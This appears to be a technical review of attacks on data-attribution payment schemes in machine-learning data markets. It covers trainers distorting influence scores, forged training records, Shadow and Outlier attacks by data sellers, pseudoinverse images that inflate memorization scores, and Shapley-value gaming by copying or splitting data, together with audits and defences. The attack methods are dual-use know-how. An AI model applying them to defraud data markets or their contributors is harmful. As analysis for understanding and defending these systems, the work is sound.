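Yadav and colleagues prove that for some datasets and examples, no choice of parameters makes the attack succeed. In logistic regression, an example's gradient always lies along its feature vector, and the parameters determine the gradient's length but cannot reverse its direction.

The proof uses a test point with features x, a training example identical to it, and another training example with features −x and the same label. The gradients of the two training examples point in opposite directions whatever the parameters are. The proof arranges the rest of the data so that the inverse Hessian doesn't mix x with other directions, so one of the two examples always has a negative score and the other a positive one. The example with the negative score can therefore never outrank the other, and adding k copies of the example with the positive score keeps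 it out of the top k.

The example that can never reach the top under the sign that Yadav and colleagues use is an exact copy of the test point, which is the most helpful training example possible. Reversing the sign would swap the two roles without affecting the theorem. The theorem shows only that such examples exist, not how common they are or whether they account for the failures in the experiments, where the search may have stopped at a poor solution.

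### Why the trainer doesn't just report false scores

Making up the scores seems easier than changing the model, but Yadav and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows the parameters and can submit test points would catch this, even without the training data. The influence formula multiplies the test-loss gradient by quantities that don't depend on the test point, so once the auditor has seen the scores for enough test points, the formula determines the scores for every other one.

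In the one-parameter model, a single test point is enough. With the parameter fitted at 4, the test-loss gradient is −1 for a test point at 5 and −2 for one at 6, so moving the test point from 5 to 6 must double every score. A trainer who made up new numbers for each query would fail this check.

A trainer who lies consistently would pass the audit. Suppose the trainer always swaps the scores of the points 1 and 10. For the test point at 5, it reports −6, +2, +1 and +3 instead of +3, +2, +1 and −6. For the test point at 6, it reports −12, +4, +2 and +6. Every score doubles, as it should. The audit only tests whether the scores depend on the test point in the right way, so it cannot reveal that the trainer has credited one vendor with another's data. Yadav and colleagues leave subtler false scores to future work, but swapping scores takes much less effort than their attack on the model.

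The audit also needs about as many test points as the model has parameters. That is roughly 200,000 for the Caltech-101 classifier, but its test set has 1,736 photographs.

A payer who halves every score to halve its bill would also pass this audit. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) consider this case in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*. They treat scores as predictions of how a model would behave if trained on other subsets of the data. Retraining on a few random subsets and measuring the prediction error isn't enough to verify the scores, because a verifier may accept an error of 0.22 without knowing that honest scores would have achieved 0.022. Their protocol therefore checks how far the error is from the lowest possible one. For a tolerance of ε, the number of models that the verifier must train grows as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

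The verifier trains its own models, so tampering with the released model's parameters wouldn't help the trainer. But the verifier needs the whole training set, which a single vendor doesn't have. The trainer could also use the tolerance to favour one contributor. If the random subsets include each example with probability one half, the extra error equals the sum of the squared changes to the scores, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the trainer could raise one score by 0.1. With 10,000 examples and a model output between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square honest score is at most 0.01. One contributor could therefore receive ten times a typical score.

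### Rescaling the weights to make another model less fair

Yadav and colleagues' second attack targets a method that uses influence scores to make a model fairer. The method scores the training data on a base model, uses the scores to reweight the examples, and trains a second model on the result. An attacker who trains the base model can distort the scores to make the second model less fair, without promoting any particular example.

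The attack multiplies every parameter of the base model by the same positive number. Logistic regression predicts a label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, so rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels or the accuracy. It does change the model's confidence, which affects the gradients and the Hessian, so the scores change.

The researchers tested this on three standard datasets on income, credit risk and the rearrest of defendants. They measured the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction. The attack changed this gap by up to 16%, while the second model's accuracy stayed about the same. The effect didn't grow steadily with the scaling factor, but the attacker only needs one factor that works. A buyer who checked the base model's predicted probabilities against real outcomes might notice the attack, since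 rescaling a well-calibrated model makes it overconfident or underconfident.

### Checking that the model is a minimum of its loss

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. The simpler one is to check that the parameters are at least a local minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. An auditor with the training data can compute the gradient of the average loss, which should be zero. In the one-parameter model, the gradient is zero at the honest fit of 4, but it is 2 at the manipulated value of 6, so the check would detect the manipulation.

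Whether rescaled weights would pass the check depends on the data and the loss. For example, a logistic regression with one weight might be trained on four inputs, each equal to 1, with three labelled positive and one negative. The loss is lowest at a weight of 1.10, where the model gives the positive label a probability of 75%. Doubling the weight raises that probability to 90%. The predicted label stays the same, but the gradient rises from 0 to 0.15, so the rescaled model fails the check.

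If all four labels are positive, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows and has no minimum. The gradient is −0.25 at a weight of 1.10 and −0.10 at 2.20, so the rescaled model looks closer to a minimum than the original. The same happens whenever a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, which may well be possible with 2,048 features and a few thousand photographs.

A penalty on large weights restores a single minimum. The base models in the fairness experiments had such a penalty, so their rescaled versions would fail an exact check. But the auditor has to know the penalty's strength in advance. Otherwise the trainer could choose a weaker one, train honestly and get larger weights that minimize the new loss.

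The check is less useful for deep networks. Developers usually stop training them before reaching a minimum, so the auditor would have to accept a gradient that is only roughly zero. A deep network's loss can also have many minima, so a trainer could train several models from different random seeds and release the one whose scores it liked best.

### Proofs of honest training

The other suggested defence is a zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer first publishes a commitment to its dataset (a kind of digital fingerprint). It then proves that the model came from running the stated algorithm on that dataset, without revealing the data or the parameters. Yadav and colleagues point to two such systems, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) and *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023). zkDL takes less than a second to prove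 one training update of a network with over 10 million parameters, far more than the classifiers in the attack have.

These systems are far from able to handle large language models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that existing proofs cover at most one fine-tuning step of a model with about 13 billion parameters. They cite an estimate that proving a full training run with current methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their own design would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs, but they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years.

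A proof of training would rule out the shifted and rescaled parameters if the commitment also covered the random seed, the penalty and the stopping point. It would not show that the trainer computed the scores correctly, so ruling out a consistent lie about the scores would require a separate proof.

### Forging the training record

Instead of a cryptographic proof, a trainer can hand over a record of its training run, with the parameters at each step and the batch of examples used to update them. A verifier repeats the steps and compares the results. Several papers have argued that a model owner can forge such a record by replacing a batch with different examples that produce nearly the same gradient. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), the owner uses a forged record to deny having trained on a particular example. In a data market, the owner could use the same record to justify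 not paying for that example. Unlike Yadav and colleagues' trainer, which keeps the data and changes the model, a forger changes only the data it claims to have used.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing forgeries are easy to detect. Repeating an honest training step usually introduces a small error in the parameters, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and round the results. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, this error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on another. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times in the least precise one.

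Replacing one example in a large batch is easier, and the error sometimes came close to the honest level. This happened mostly when the model already fitted the example well, since its gradient was then small and many other examples could take its place. Early in training the gradient is larger and a good replacement is hard to find, but the forger has to replace the example then too, because it normally appears once in every pass through the data.

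The verifier still has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier that allows 10⁻⁸, based on tests with its own processor, and so rejects a genuine record made on another processor, where the error can reach 10⁻⁶. A looser limit lets some forgeries through. The verifier also needs the training data and must repeat every step to check the whole record, which takes about as much computation as the original training.

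A better forgery would match the gradient exactly, but Suliman and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a fully connected network trained on one example at a time. With larger batches, there can be infinitely many exact matches, but the known methods produce inputs that are not valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the examples that nearly match a given gradient occupy a tiny part of the space of possible data. A forger would therefore probably need unusual examples, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests. However, this result shows only that a random example is unlikely to match, and doesn't rule out finding a match by deliberate search.

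A dishonest trainer can also avoid recomputation errors by actually training on the substitute batches. Every recorded step is then genuine, and the final model may still be close to the one the original data would have produced. Even a zero-knowledge proof would not expose the substitution if it covered only the updates. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore adds protection against two known forging methods, one of which relies on the trainer controlling the choice of batches, which is supposed to be random.

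## A data seller who can sample the training distribution

A data seller has far less control than a party that trains the model. It supplies examples but never sees the model's parameters, and the developer calculates its payment. Even so, the Shadow Attack by Wang and colleagues at least doubled the seller's share of the payments by slightly altering the examples it sold. The attack relies entirely on surrogate models.

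### The payment scheme

The scheme has two rounds of data collection. In the first, a developer gathers training data and trains a model. In the second, it gathers more data, including the seller's examples, and trains again. It then scores every training example against every point in a validation set. For each validation point, the k highest-scoring training examples each earn a fixed payment, and the rest earn nothing. If V is the validation set and S is the set of examples from one seller, the seller's compensation share is

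c(S) = (1 / k|V|) Σ (number of examples from S in the top k for v), summed over all v in V

With two validation points and k = 3, for instance, there are six payments. A seller with one example in the first point's top three and two in the second point's top three collects half the money.

The rule of paying the top k comes from *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for royalties on AI-generated music. The later version describes payments that grow with each work's contribution and with how often people play the generated music. In its simulations, the choice of payout rule strongly affected how unequal the creators' incomes were.

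The choice also affects a dishonest seller's best strategy. Under the top-k rule, a score just above the cut-off earns as much as a very high one, so the seller wants many examples just above the cut-off. The number of payments is also fixed, so each payment the seller gains is one that somebody else loses.

### What the seller knows

The seller doesn't have the developer's training set, the other contributors' data, the model's parameters or the validation set. It doesn't need to know the attribution method, and it sends the model no queries. (Wang and colleagues' second attack, the Outlier Attack, works the other way round and relies on queries.)

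Two assumptions make up for these gaps. The first, access, means that the seller knows the training algorithm and can draw fresh examples from the distribution the training data came from. The second, persistence, means that the developer's training and validation data change little between the two rounds. Without persistence, a seller who studied the first round would be preparing for a model that no longer exists when the developer pays.

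### Shadow training

The attack takes its name and main idea from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016). Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. A model often gives more confident answers on records it has trained on, but an outsider doesn't know how large a difference to expect.

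Shokri and colleagues solved this by having the attacker train several "shadow" copies of the target model on data distributed like the target's training data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so it can train a classifier to tell the models' answers on those records from their answers on new ones. It then queries the target about the record in question and runs the classifier on the answer.

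The method remains standard in research on membership inference, but it now takes more computation. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, a 2025 paper, notes that leading versions require training hundreds of shadow models.

Shokri's attacker learns a pattern on the copies and applies it to the target's answers. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the seller uses the same kind of copies to find out which changes to its images would raise their scores, and never has to contact the target. This makes the attack harder to notice, but it also prevents the seller from checking its copies against the target.

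### From surrogates to altered images

The attack has four steps:

1. Draw several auxiliary training sets from the distribution, along with an auxiliary validation set.
2. Train one surrogate on each auxiliary training set combined with the seller's own examples.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the seller's images affects their attribution scores on the surrogates.
4. Change the pixels in small steps that raise the scores, keeping every change within a set limit so that the images still look normal.

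The seller adds its own images to the surrogates' training data because the developer will train on them too. A model behaves differently on images it has trained on than on new ones, a difference that membership inference exploits. A surrogate trained without the seller's images would therefore give misleading gradients for them.

The third step cannot use the compensation share directly. An image is either in the top k or outside it, so a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the share exactly where it was, and the gradient is zero. The attack therefore maximises the scores themselves, using Grad-Dot, the dot product of the two loss gradients. It adds up the scores of the seller's examples over the auxiliary validation points and averages over the surrogates:

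(1/M) Σ ∇L(v, θₘ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₘ), summed over the M surrogates, the validation points v and the seller's examples z

This sum changes smoothly with the pixels, but the developer pays only for scores that reach the top k at a validation point. Suppose that a score of 10 is enough at each of ten validation points. An image that scores 200 at one point and 0 at the others earns one payment, while an image that scores 12 at every point earns ten. Yet the first image has the higher sum, 200 compared with 120. The sum would be a better objective if the developer paid in proportion to the scores.

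The one-parameter model with data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why several surrogates help. For a test point at 5, Grad-Dot gives an example z the score (θ − 5)(θ − z), so raising z by 1 changes its score by 5 − θ. The seller owns the point at 10 and has surrogates with fits of 3, 3.5 and 6. The predicted changes are +2, +1.5 and −1, which average about +0.8. The seller therefore raises its point, which is correct because the real fit is 4. With only the surrogate at 6, the seller would have lowered it.

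The same model shows a weakness of computing the scores at fixed parameters. With the fit held at 4, moving the seller's point from 10 to 11 raises its score from 6 to 7. But when the developer trains on the altered point, the fit moves to 4.25, closer to the test point, and the score falls to about 5.1. The closer fit leaves less for any example to contribute. The effect would be much smaller for a seller who supplies 1% of the data and so hardly moves the fit.

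### Why Grad-Dot can stand in for the buyer's method

Grad-Dot leaves out the inverse Hessian, which saves an attacker even more computation than it saves a developer. The attacker must compute the score's gradient with respect to every pixel, at every step and on every surrogate, and without the inverse Hessian this takes only ordinary differentiation.

The substitution works because the other gradient-based methods use the same two gradients as Grad-Dot. Let g be the gradient of the test loss and q the gradient of the training loss on the seller's image. Grad-Dot scores the image as gᵀq, and the influence function, with the sign that makes helpful examples positive, scores it as gᵀH⁻¹q. The quickest way to raise gᵀq is to add ηg to q, where η is a small positive number. This changes the influence score by η gᵀH⁻¹g, which is positive when the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained parameters.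 The same reasoning applies to TRAK because its formula has a similar form.

In the two-parameter example used for gradient matching, the Hessian has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and g is (1, 1). Adding g to the image's gradient raises Grad-Dot by 2 and the influence score by 1.25.

The seller can change only pixels, so it cannot move the gradient wherever it likes. If the available pixel changes moved q by (−1, 2), Grad-Dot would rise by 1 while the influence score fell by 0.5. The two methods therefore tend to agree, but not always, and they should agree least where the loss curves much more in some directions than in others.

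Grad-Dot would be a poorer substitute if the developer used Shapley values or retrained the model without each example in turn. Those methods measure actual changes in performance, and a seller can make an image's gradient longer without making the image more useful to train on.

### Results on images

In the main image experiments, the seller supplied 100 of the 11,000 training examples, or 0.91%. Before the attack, its share of the compensation was close to that figure, as expected for ordinary images. Wang and colleagues report that the attack raised the share to between 206% and 456% of its original value.

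A ratio of 206% means that the share slightly more than doubled, a rise of 106%. But the paper's abstract says that the attack can inflate compensation "by at least 200%", which would ordinarily mean that compensation at least tripled.

Two of the ratios also don't match the shares printed beside them, though neither discrepancy changes the conclusion. In the experiment with the largest effect, the share rose from 0.0098 to 0.0477. The final share is 487% of the initial one, but the printed ratio is 456%. In another experiment, the share rose from 0.0095 to 0.0213, which gives a ratio of 224%, but the printed ratio is 217%. These gaps are too large to come from rounding the shares to four decimal places, but they might come from averaging the ratios from repeated runs instead of dividing the average shares.

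If the developer paid out $1 million, an attack with the largest effect would raise the seller's income from $9,800 to $47,700. An honest seller would need roughly 550 ordinary images to earn that much, assuming income grows in proportion to the data supplied. The other contributors would together lose less than 4% of their income, so none would have much reason to suspect anything.

Some of the gain requires no knowledge. With a ResNet-18 as the target, adding random noise to the seller's images raised the share from 0.0095 to 0.0125, an increase of about a third. The Shadow Attack raised it from 0.0095 to 0.0213, so noise alone achieves about a quarter of that gain. Noise probably helps because a model fits noisy images less well, which makes their gradients longer and their scores more extreme. A fair measure of what the surrogates contribute is the improvement over noise, from 0.0125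 to 0.0213, or about 70%. Knowing the distribution and the training algorithm therefore still helps substantially, but less than the headline ratios suggest.

### Imperfect auxiliary data

The surrogates' data came from the same benchmark as the target's. A benchmark is a research dataset whose images all went through the same selection and processing, so a random subset represents the rest almost perfectly. The experiments therefore test a seller who lacks the developer's exact examples but has others just like them, and hardly test one who has to collect similar images elsewhere.

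Research on membership inference gives some idea of how much a worse sample might weaken an attack. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that Google's training service had built from records of the places people visited. They measured precision, the fraction of records identified as training data that really were. Guessing would give 0.5. Precision was 0.678 with shadow models trained on real data, 0.666 after they replaced 10% of the features in that data with random values, and 0.613 after they replaced 20%.

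They also tried shadow models with no real data. For a model trained on shopping records, precision fell from 0.935 with real data to 0.795 with artificial records generated from the overall frequency of each purchase. It was 0.896 when they searched for records that the target classified confidently, though the attack then found only about half of the training records. The search took an average of 156 queries per record, so a seller who cannot query the model can't use it. Generating records from purchase frequencies needs no queries, but it treats every feature as independent. That assumption is tolerable for a list of purchases, but it makes the method useless for photographs because neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

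Missing an entire category of data weakens an attack more than noise does. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) removed one class at a time from the shadow models' training data, then tested attacks on images from that class. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs they sorted into 20 broad classes, a leading attack correctly identified an average of 1.4% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, which is barely better than chance. A shadow model that has never trained on a class gives it almost no probability, so its outputs reveal nothing about how the target model treats that class.

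A data seller could easily know only part of what the developer's validation set contains. A photographer who sells pictures of birds may have no idea that the set also contains aircraft. This would probably do limited harm to the seller's attack, because the developer pays separately for each validation point. The seller could still win payments on the bird pictures and would miss only the payments on pictures it had not prepared for.

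*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) argues that assuming near-perfect auxiliary data and a copy of the target's training process overstates the threat, since even mild mismatches can distort an attack's scores. How far this applies to data sellers is uncertain. A membership attacker has to judge whether the target's confidence in a record is unusually high, so the attacker's surrogates must reproduce that confidence accurately. The seller only needs to know which way to change its pixels, and a surrogate can give the right direction even when its scores are much too large or too small.

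### A guessed training algorithm

Wang and colleagues did test one mismatch in model architecture. They attacked a ResNet-18 using surrogates that were ResNet-9s, a smaller network of the same general design, and the attack still more than doubled the seller's share. The seller therefore doesn't need to know the exact architecture.

However, a network related to the target makes for an easy test. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) compared matched and mismatched shadow models for membership inference. Differences within a family of networks generally had little effect, while differences between families could weaken the attack considerably. Gradient matching showed the same pattern: images that Geiping and colleagues designed on a ResNet-18 mostly failed against a VGG11. The ResNet-9 result is therefore good evidence only for a seller who knows the type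 of network.

The seller may also have to guess the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the developer chooses before training. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) found that a membership attack was significantly weaker when the surrogates used the settings that made them most accurate instead of the target's own settings. Two models with the same overall accuracy can still behave very differently on a particular image.

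Pradhan and colleagues could recover nearly all of the lost strength by choosing settings that made the surrogates' losses resemble the target's. But measuring the target's losses requires queries, which this seller is not assumed to have. Without them, the seller would have to rely on published details or train surrogates with a range of plausible settings.

Shokri and colleagues also trained shadow models on the same commercial service that had trained the target, so the attacker didn't need to know the algorithm. This doesn't help a data seller if the service returns only predictions, because the Shadow Attack needs the surrogates' gradients.

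Besides guessing the algorithm correctly, the seller has to guess how the developer combines data from different contributors. When Gao and colleagues adapted the Shadow Attack to federated training, its gains were limited or inconsistent.

Cost also limits the seller when the target model is large. Training a few small image classifiers is cheap compared with the extra $37,900 in the example above. But training several surrogates for a large music or language model could easily cost more than a single seller would gain, unless the seller could fine-tune a public model.

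### Data that change between rounds

Persistence is a reasonable assumption for a developer who keeps its old data and adds a little each year, because the old examples then dominate the training set and the model changes slowly. The experiments almost guaranteed persistence, since a benchmark doesn't change between rounds.

Real collections can change faster. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which models attribution-based payments for music, cites the streaming service Deezer's April 2026 announcement that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of new uploads. A developer's collection of recent uploads would be very different from one assembled a few years earlier. The paper leaves catalogues that grow over time to future work, so its payment model doesn't cover the repeated collection that the Shadow Attack depends on.

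In the one-parameter model, a change in other people's data can make the attack lower the seller's score. The seller raised its point from 10 to 11 because the fit was 4, below the test point at 5. If new data from other contributors moved the fit to 6, the original point at 10 would score −4 and the altered point at 11 would score −5.

A developer could draw a new validation set for every round and keep it secret, but this would help only if the new set came from a different distribution. The Shadow Attack works without the actual validation points, so a fresh sample from the same distribution would leave the attacking seller no worse off. Changing what the validation set measures would disrupt the attack more, though it would also change what honest sellers earn.

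## Data sellers with only queries, or with no access to the model

A seller who cannot sample the training distribution has little data to train surrogates on. Wang and colleagues expect this to be usual for large generative models, because outsiders can hardly guess what the full training data look like. Many such models answer queries, and the Outlier Attack needs no access to the model beyond that. It assumes the same payment scheme as the Shadow Attack and, like that attack, requires the developer to keep most of its data from one round to the next.

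### Why unusual examples score high

A training example's gradient tends to be long when the model fits the example badly, so unusual examples tend to get extreme scores. Statisticians were already using influence to find outliers in the 1970s.

Extreme scores can be negative as well as positive, but the payment rule ignores the negative ones. In the one-parameter model with a fit of 4, Grad-Dot gives a training point at 10 a score of +6 for a test point at 5 and −6 for a test point at 3. A training point at 4 scores 0 for both. If the developer added up the scores, both training points would total 0. If the developer instead pays the highest scorers at each test point, the seller of the point at 10 can be paid for the +6 with no deduction for the −6.

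The seller has to make its images unusual compared with data it has never seen, while keeping them realistic enough to pass a quality filter. If the developer's current model gives an image's correct label a low probability, the image is probably unlike the training data. The seller therefore starts with real images and makes small pixel changes that raise the model's loss. Attackers normally use such images, called adversarial examples, to fool a finished model, but here the seller submits them as training data.

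Changing the label would raise the loss with less effort, but a mislabelled image trains the model to give wrong answers, so it usually gets a negative score, and the developer can spot it more easily. An altered picture of a 7 that keeps its label still trains the model to recognise 7s.

### Raising the loss through queries

For the simplest target, a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the attack raises one pixel slightly and queries the model, then lowers the pixel and queries again. The difference shows which way to move that pixel. An image of 784 pixels takes 1,568 queries, so 100 images take about 157,000.

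For the other image classifiers, the attack goes through the pixel values one at a time, tries a change in each direction and keeps any change that raises the loss. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so one pass can take up to 6,144 queries. A developer who looked for long runs of nearly identical queries might notice the attack. Both methods need the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so they would not work on a service that returned only its top label.

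### What the theorem proves

The seller raises the loss of the current model, but its payment depends on a later model that has trained on the altered images. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, influence scores differ little between the two models. If k of the n training examples change and the developer retrains, each example's score changes by an amount of order k/n.

In the one-parameter model, which has only four data points, retraining lowered the altered point's score from 7 to about 5.1. If the dataset instead contains each of the four values 250 times and only one of the 10s changes to 11, that point's score after retraining is 6.99.

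The proof assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. It also assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate and that the gradients, second derivatives and scores are bounded. Deep networks don't meet these conditions. After training on an altered image, a deep network may fit it almost perfectly, which would shrink the image's gradient and score.

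Even for convex models, the theorem doesn't prove that the attack works. It compares an altered image's scores on two models, but doesn't compare the altered image's score with the original's. Wang and colleagues argue only that a longer gradient tends to mean a higher score. A score shift of order k/n could also move an image below the cut-off for payment. In the main image experiments, about 1,000 of the 11,000 training examples are new in the second round, so k/n is about 9%.

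### Results, and why fewer resources sometimes did better

The table shows how many times larger the seller's compensation share was after each attack.

| Data and target model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Digits, small network | Shapley value | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
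| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, NanoGPT | TRAK | not tested | 2.6 |

NanoGPT is a small language model that predicts one character at a time. The seller supplied 20 of 6,274 passages, and the seller's share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. The attack replaced 15 characters in each passage. The model processes 64 characters at once, and if each passage was that long, the attack changed nearly a quarter of the text. A reader would notice this, whereas the changes to the images were barely visible.

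Knowing the model's parameters helped on the ResNet-18 but made little difference on the logistic regression. An attacker who raised the loss using the model's true gradients reached a ratio of 2.3 on the ResNet-18, compared with 1.9 using queries. On the logistic regression, the ratios were 6.6 and 6.4. Random noise alone had raised the seller's share on the ResNet-18 by about a third, so the queries contributed less there than the ratio of 1.9 suggests.

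The Outlier Attack beat the Shadow Attack on both MNIST models. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but one advantage of the Outlier Attack is that it queries the developer's own model. The Shadow Attack uses surrogates trained on other images, and on MNIST each surrogate had only about half as many training images as the developer's model.

The Shadow Attack's objective may also be a handicap. An image's total Grad-Dot score over the validation points is the dot product of its gradient with the sum of the validation gradients. Training brings the sum of the training gradients close to zero, and if the model generalizes well, the sum of the validation gradients is also small. The surrogates then provide little information about which way to change the pixels. The Outlier Attack instead raises the image's loss, which lengthens its gradient whatever the validation points are. This would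 explain why the Outlier Attack did better than the Shadow Attack on MNIST, which simple models learn well, and worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where the ratios were 6.2 and 20.1.

However, which attack did better depended on the amount of data in the first round. With 5,000 examples instead of 10,000, the Shadow Attack did better on both MNIST models. With 15,000, the Outlier Attack did better on CIFAR-10, by 3.8 to 1.6. The two MNIST wins are therefore weak evidence that queries are generally more useful than knowledge of the distribution.

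Large ratios can also be misleading. On the convolutional network with 15,000 first-round examples, the Outlier Attack multiplied the seller's share by 25.5, from 0.02% to 0.51%. But the seller supplied 0.63% of the data, so even after the attack it earned less than an average contributor would for the same number of images.

Two changes by the developer didn't reliably stop the attack. When the developer paid only for validation images that the model classified correctly, the ratios ranged from 2.1 to 6.1. When it also trained on randomly cropped and distorted copies, they ranged from 2.9 to 8.2.

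A developer could instead look for unusual examples directly, using self-influence, an example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, for a suitable measure of distance between datasets, self-influence also determines how fast attribution scores can change when the data distribution shifts. So the examples with the least stable scores are the ones an outlier detector would flag. Holding them back for review would also delay payment to honest sellers who supply rare examples.

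### Replacing an image with its pseudoinverse

Some proposals use a form of self-influence to set the price of data, which removes the need for a validation set. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, study sellers who manipulate such a price. The memorization score of a training example with input x and label y is

P(model trained with the example labels x as y) − P(model trained without it labels x as y)

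If 95% of models trained with a photograph predict its assigned label and 35% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.6. An ordinary picture of a 7 scores close to 0 because a model would recognise it anyway. A high score is poor evidence that an example is useful. The argument for paying more for high scores is that models need to memorize rare examples to handle rare cases well, but a mislabelled photograph can also score high, since a model is unlikely to give it the wrong label without having trained on it.

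In this attack, the seller treats each image as a matrix (a grid of numbers), replaces it with its pseudoinverse, rescales the result and keeps the label. Multiplying a matrix by its inverse cancels it out, and the pseudoinverse is the closest equivalent for matrices that have no inverse. For colour images, the seller transforms the red, green and blue channels separately.

The idea comes from the fact that a tiny change in a number near zero can produce a huge change in its inverse. For example, the inverse of 0.02 is 50, and the inverse of 0.01 is 100. Do and colleagues reason that such a sensitive operation will produce images that stand out from the rest of the data, and that the model can label these images correctly only by memorizing them.

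They support this with a theorem that an algorithm can have a low memorization score and yet, with a certain probability, output a question about the data whose answer on the dataset is far from the answer on the whole population. The proof builds an algorithm that releases random parts of its data and then outputs the question "How many records appear in the released parts?" The answer is large for the dataset and zero for the population, because the same exact values practically never occur again.

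Do et al. conclude that accurate algorithms can be manipulated unless they have a formal guarantee of stability, such as differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record on the output. Supporting that conclusion would require a proof about every accurate algorithm, but their proof covers only one artificial algorithm. The proof also doesn't involve pseudoinverses or neural networks, so the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

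The paper is inconsistent about what the attacker needs. The abstract describes the attack as requiring black-box access to model outputs, while the introduction describes sellers who only change their data and know neither the scoring algorithm nor the data distribution. The published procedure matches the introduction, since it takes only the image as input and makes no queries. One of the paper's comparison attacks does need a trained classifier, to push each image just across the boundary between two classes.

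The table shows the results for VGG-11, with 100 models trained for each set of scores.

| Dataset | Score of unaltered images | Rise with 10 altered | Rise with 100 altered | Rise with 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The score gain per image shrinks as the seller alters more images, probably because the altered images resemble each other and a model can learn to label one from the rest. The total gain still grows, on MNIST from about 6 points for ten images to about 200 for 1,000, so a seller paid according to the score would alter as many as possible.

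Exact memorization scores take a lot of computation, so a market would probably use a substitute that needs less, such as the model's average confidence in the correct label during training. These substitutes can be easier to fool. Do and colleagues also replaced 100 MNIST digits with pictures of clothing while keeping the digit labels. This raised the true memorization score by only 0.02, but on a ResNet-18 it put the images at the 99.8th percentile of the confidence measure.

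Pushing images just across a class boundary had almost no effect on the substitute scores, which seems to conflict with the success of the Outlier Attack. But the boundary attack stops as soon as the model's prediction changes, while the Outlier Attack keeps raising the loss as far as its limit on pixel changes allows. The two papers also measure different things, since a memorization score doesn't include the effect on other images.

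The main practical weakness is that the altered images look unnatural. Do and colleagues reply that checking large datasets by hand is impractical and that odd-looking images are sometimes useful for training. They are right about manual checking, but a developer could use an automatic filter, and they didn't test the attack against one. Checking the model's accuracy would reveal little, since a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9% with 1,000 altered images and 78.8% without the attack.

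### Copying data

A seller can also raise its payment without altering any content. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example with two sellers, A and B, who hold identical data. Either copy alone is worth 1, and so are both together. The seller whose data is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives each seller 1/2.

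Now A submits its data again under a second name. The three identical datasets are equally likely to come first, so each receives 1/3. A collects 2/3 and B's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model has not improved.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that, in markets where data add no more value to a large collection than to a small one, a seller paid by the Shapley value never loses by copying its data and posing as two sellers. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) demonstrates the effect with an honest party who held the digits 0 and 8 and a copier who held 2 and 8. As the copier added up to four replicas, its combined payment rose and the honest party's fell. Measuring the data's value with a specially designed function instead of accuracy removed the copier's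 gain.

The copier needs no knowledge of the model, the other data or the validation set, but it does need some idea of the payment rule. Under leave-one-out attribution, copying backfires. If a seller's data are unique and removing them would reduce the developer's utility by 1, the seller earns 1. Once there are two copies, removing either one makes no difference, so both earn nothing. The Outlier Attack depends less on the rule. On the small digits network, it multiplied the seller's share by 1.9 under the Shapley value, 2.4 under influence functions and 2.6 under TRAK.

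### Splitting one seller into several

Removing duplicates doesn't stop a seller from dividing its data among several accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which A's data and B's data are worthless separately and worth 1 together. The credit goes to whoever arrives last, averaged over both orders, so each receives 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both halves, each of the three parts receives 1/3, and A collects 2/3 instead of 1/2.

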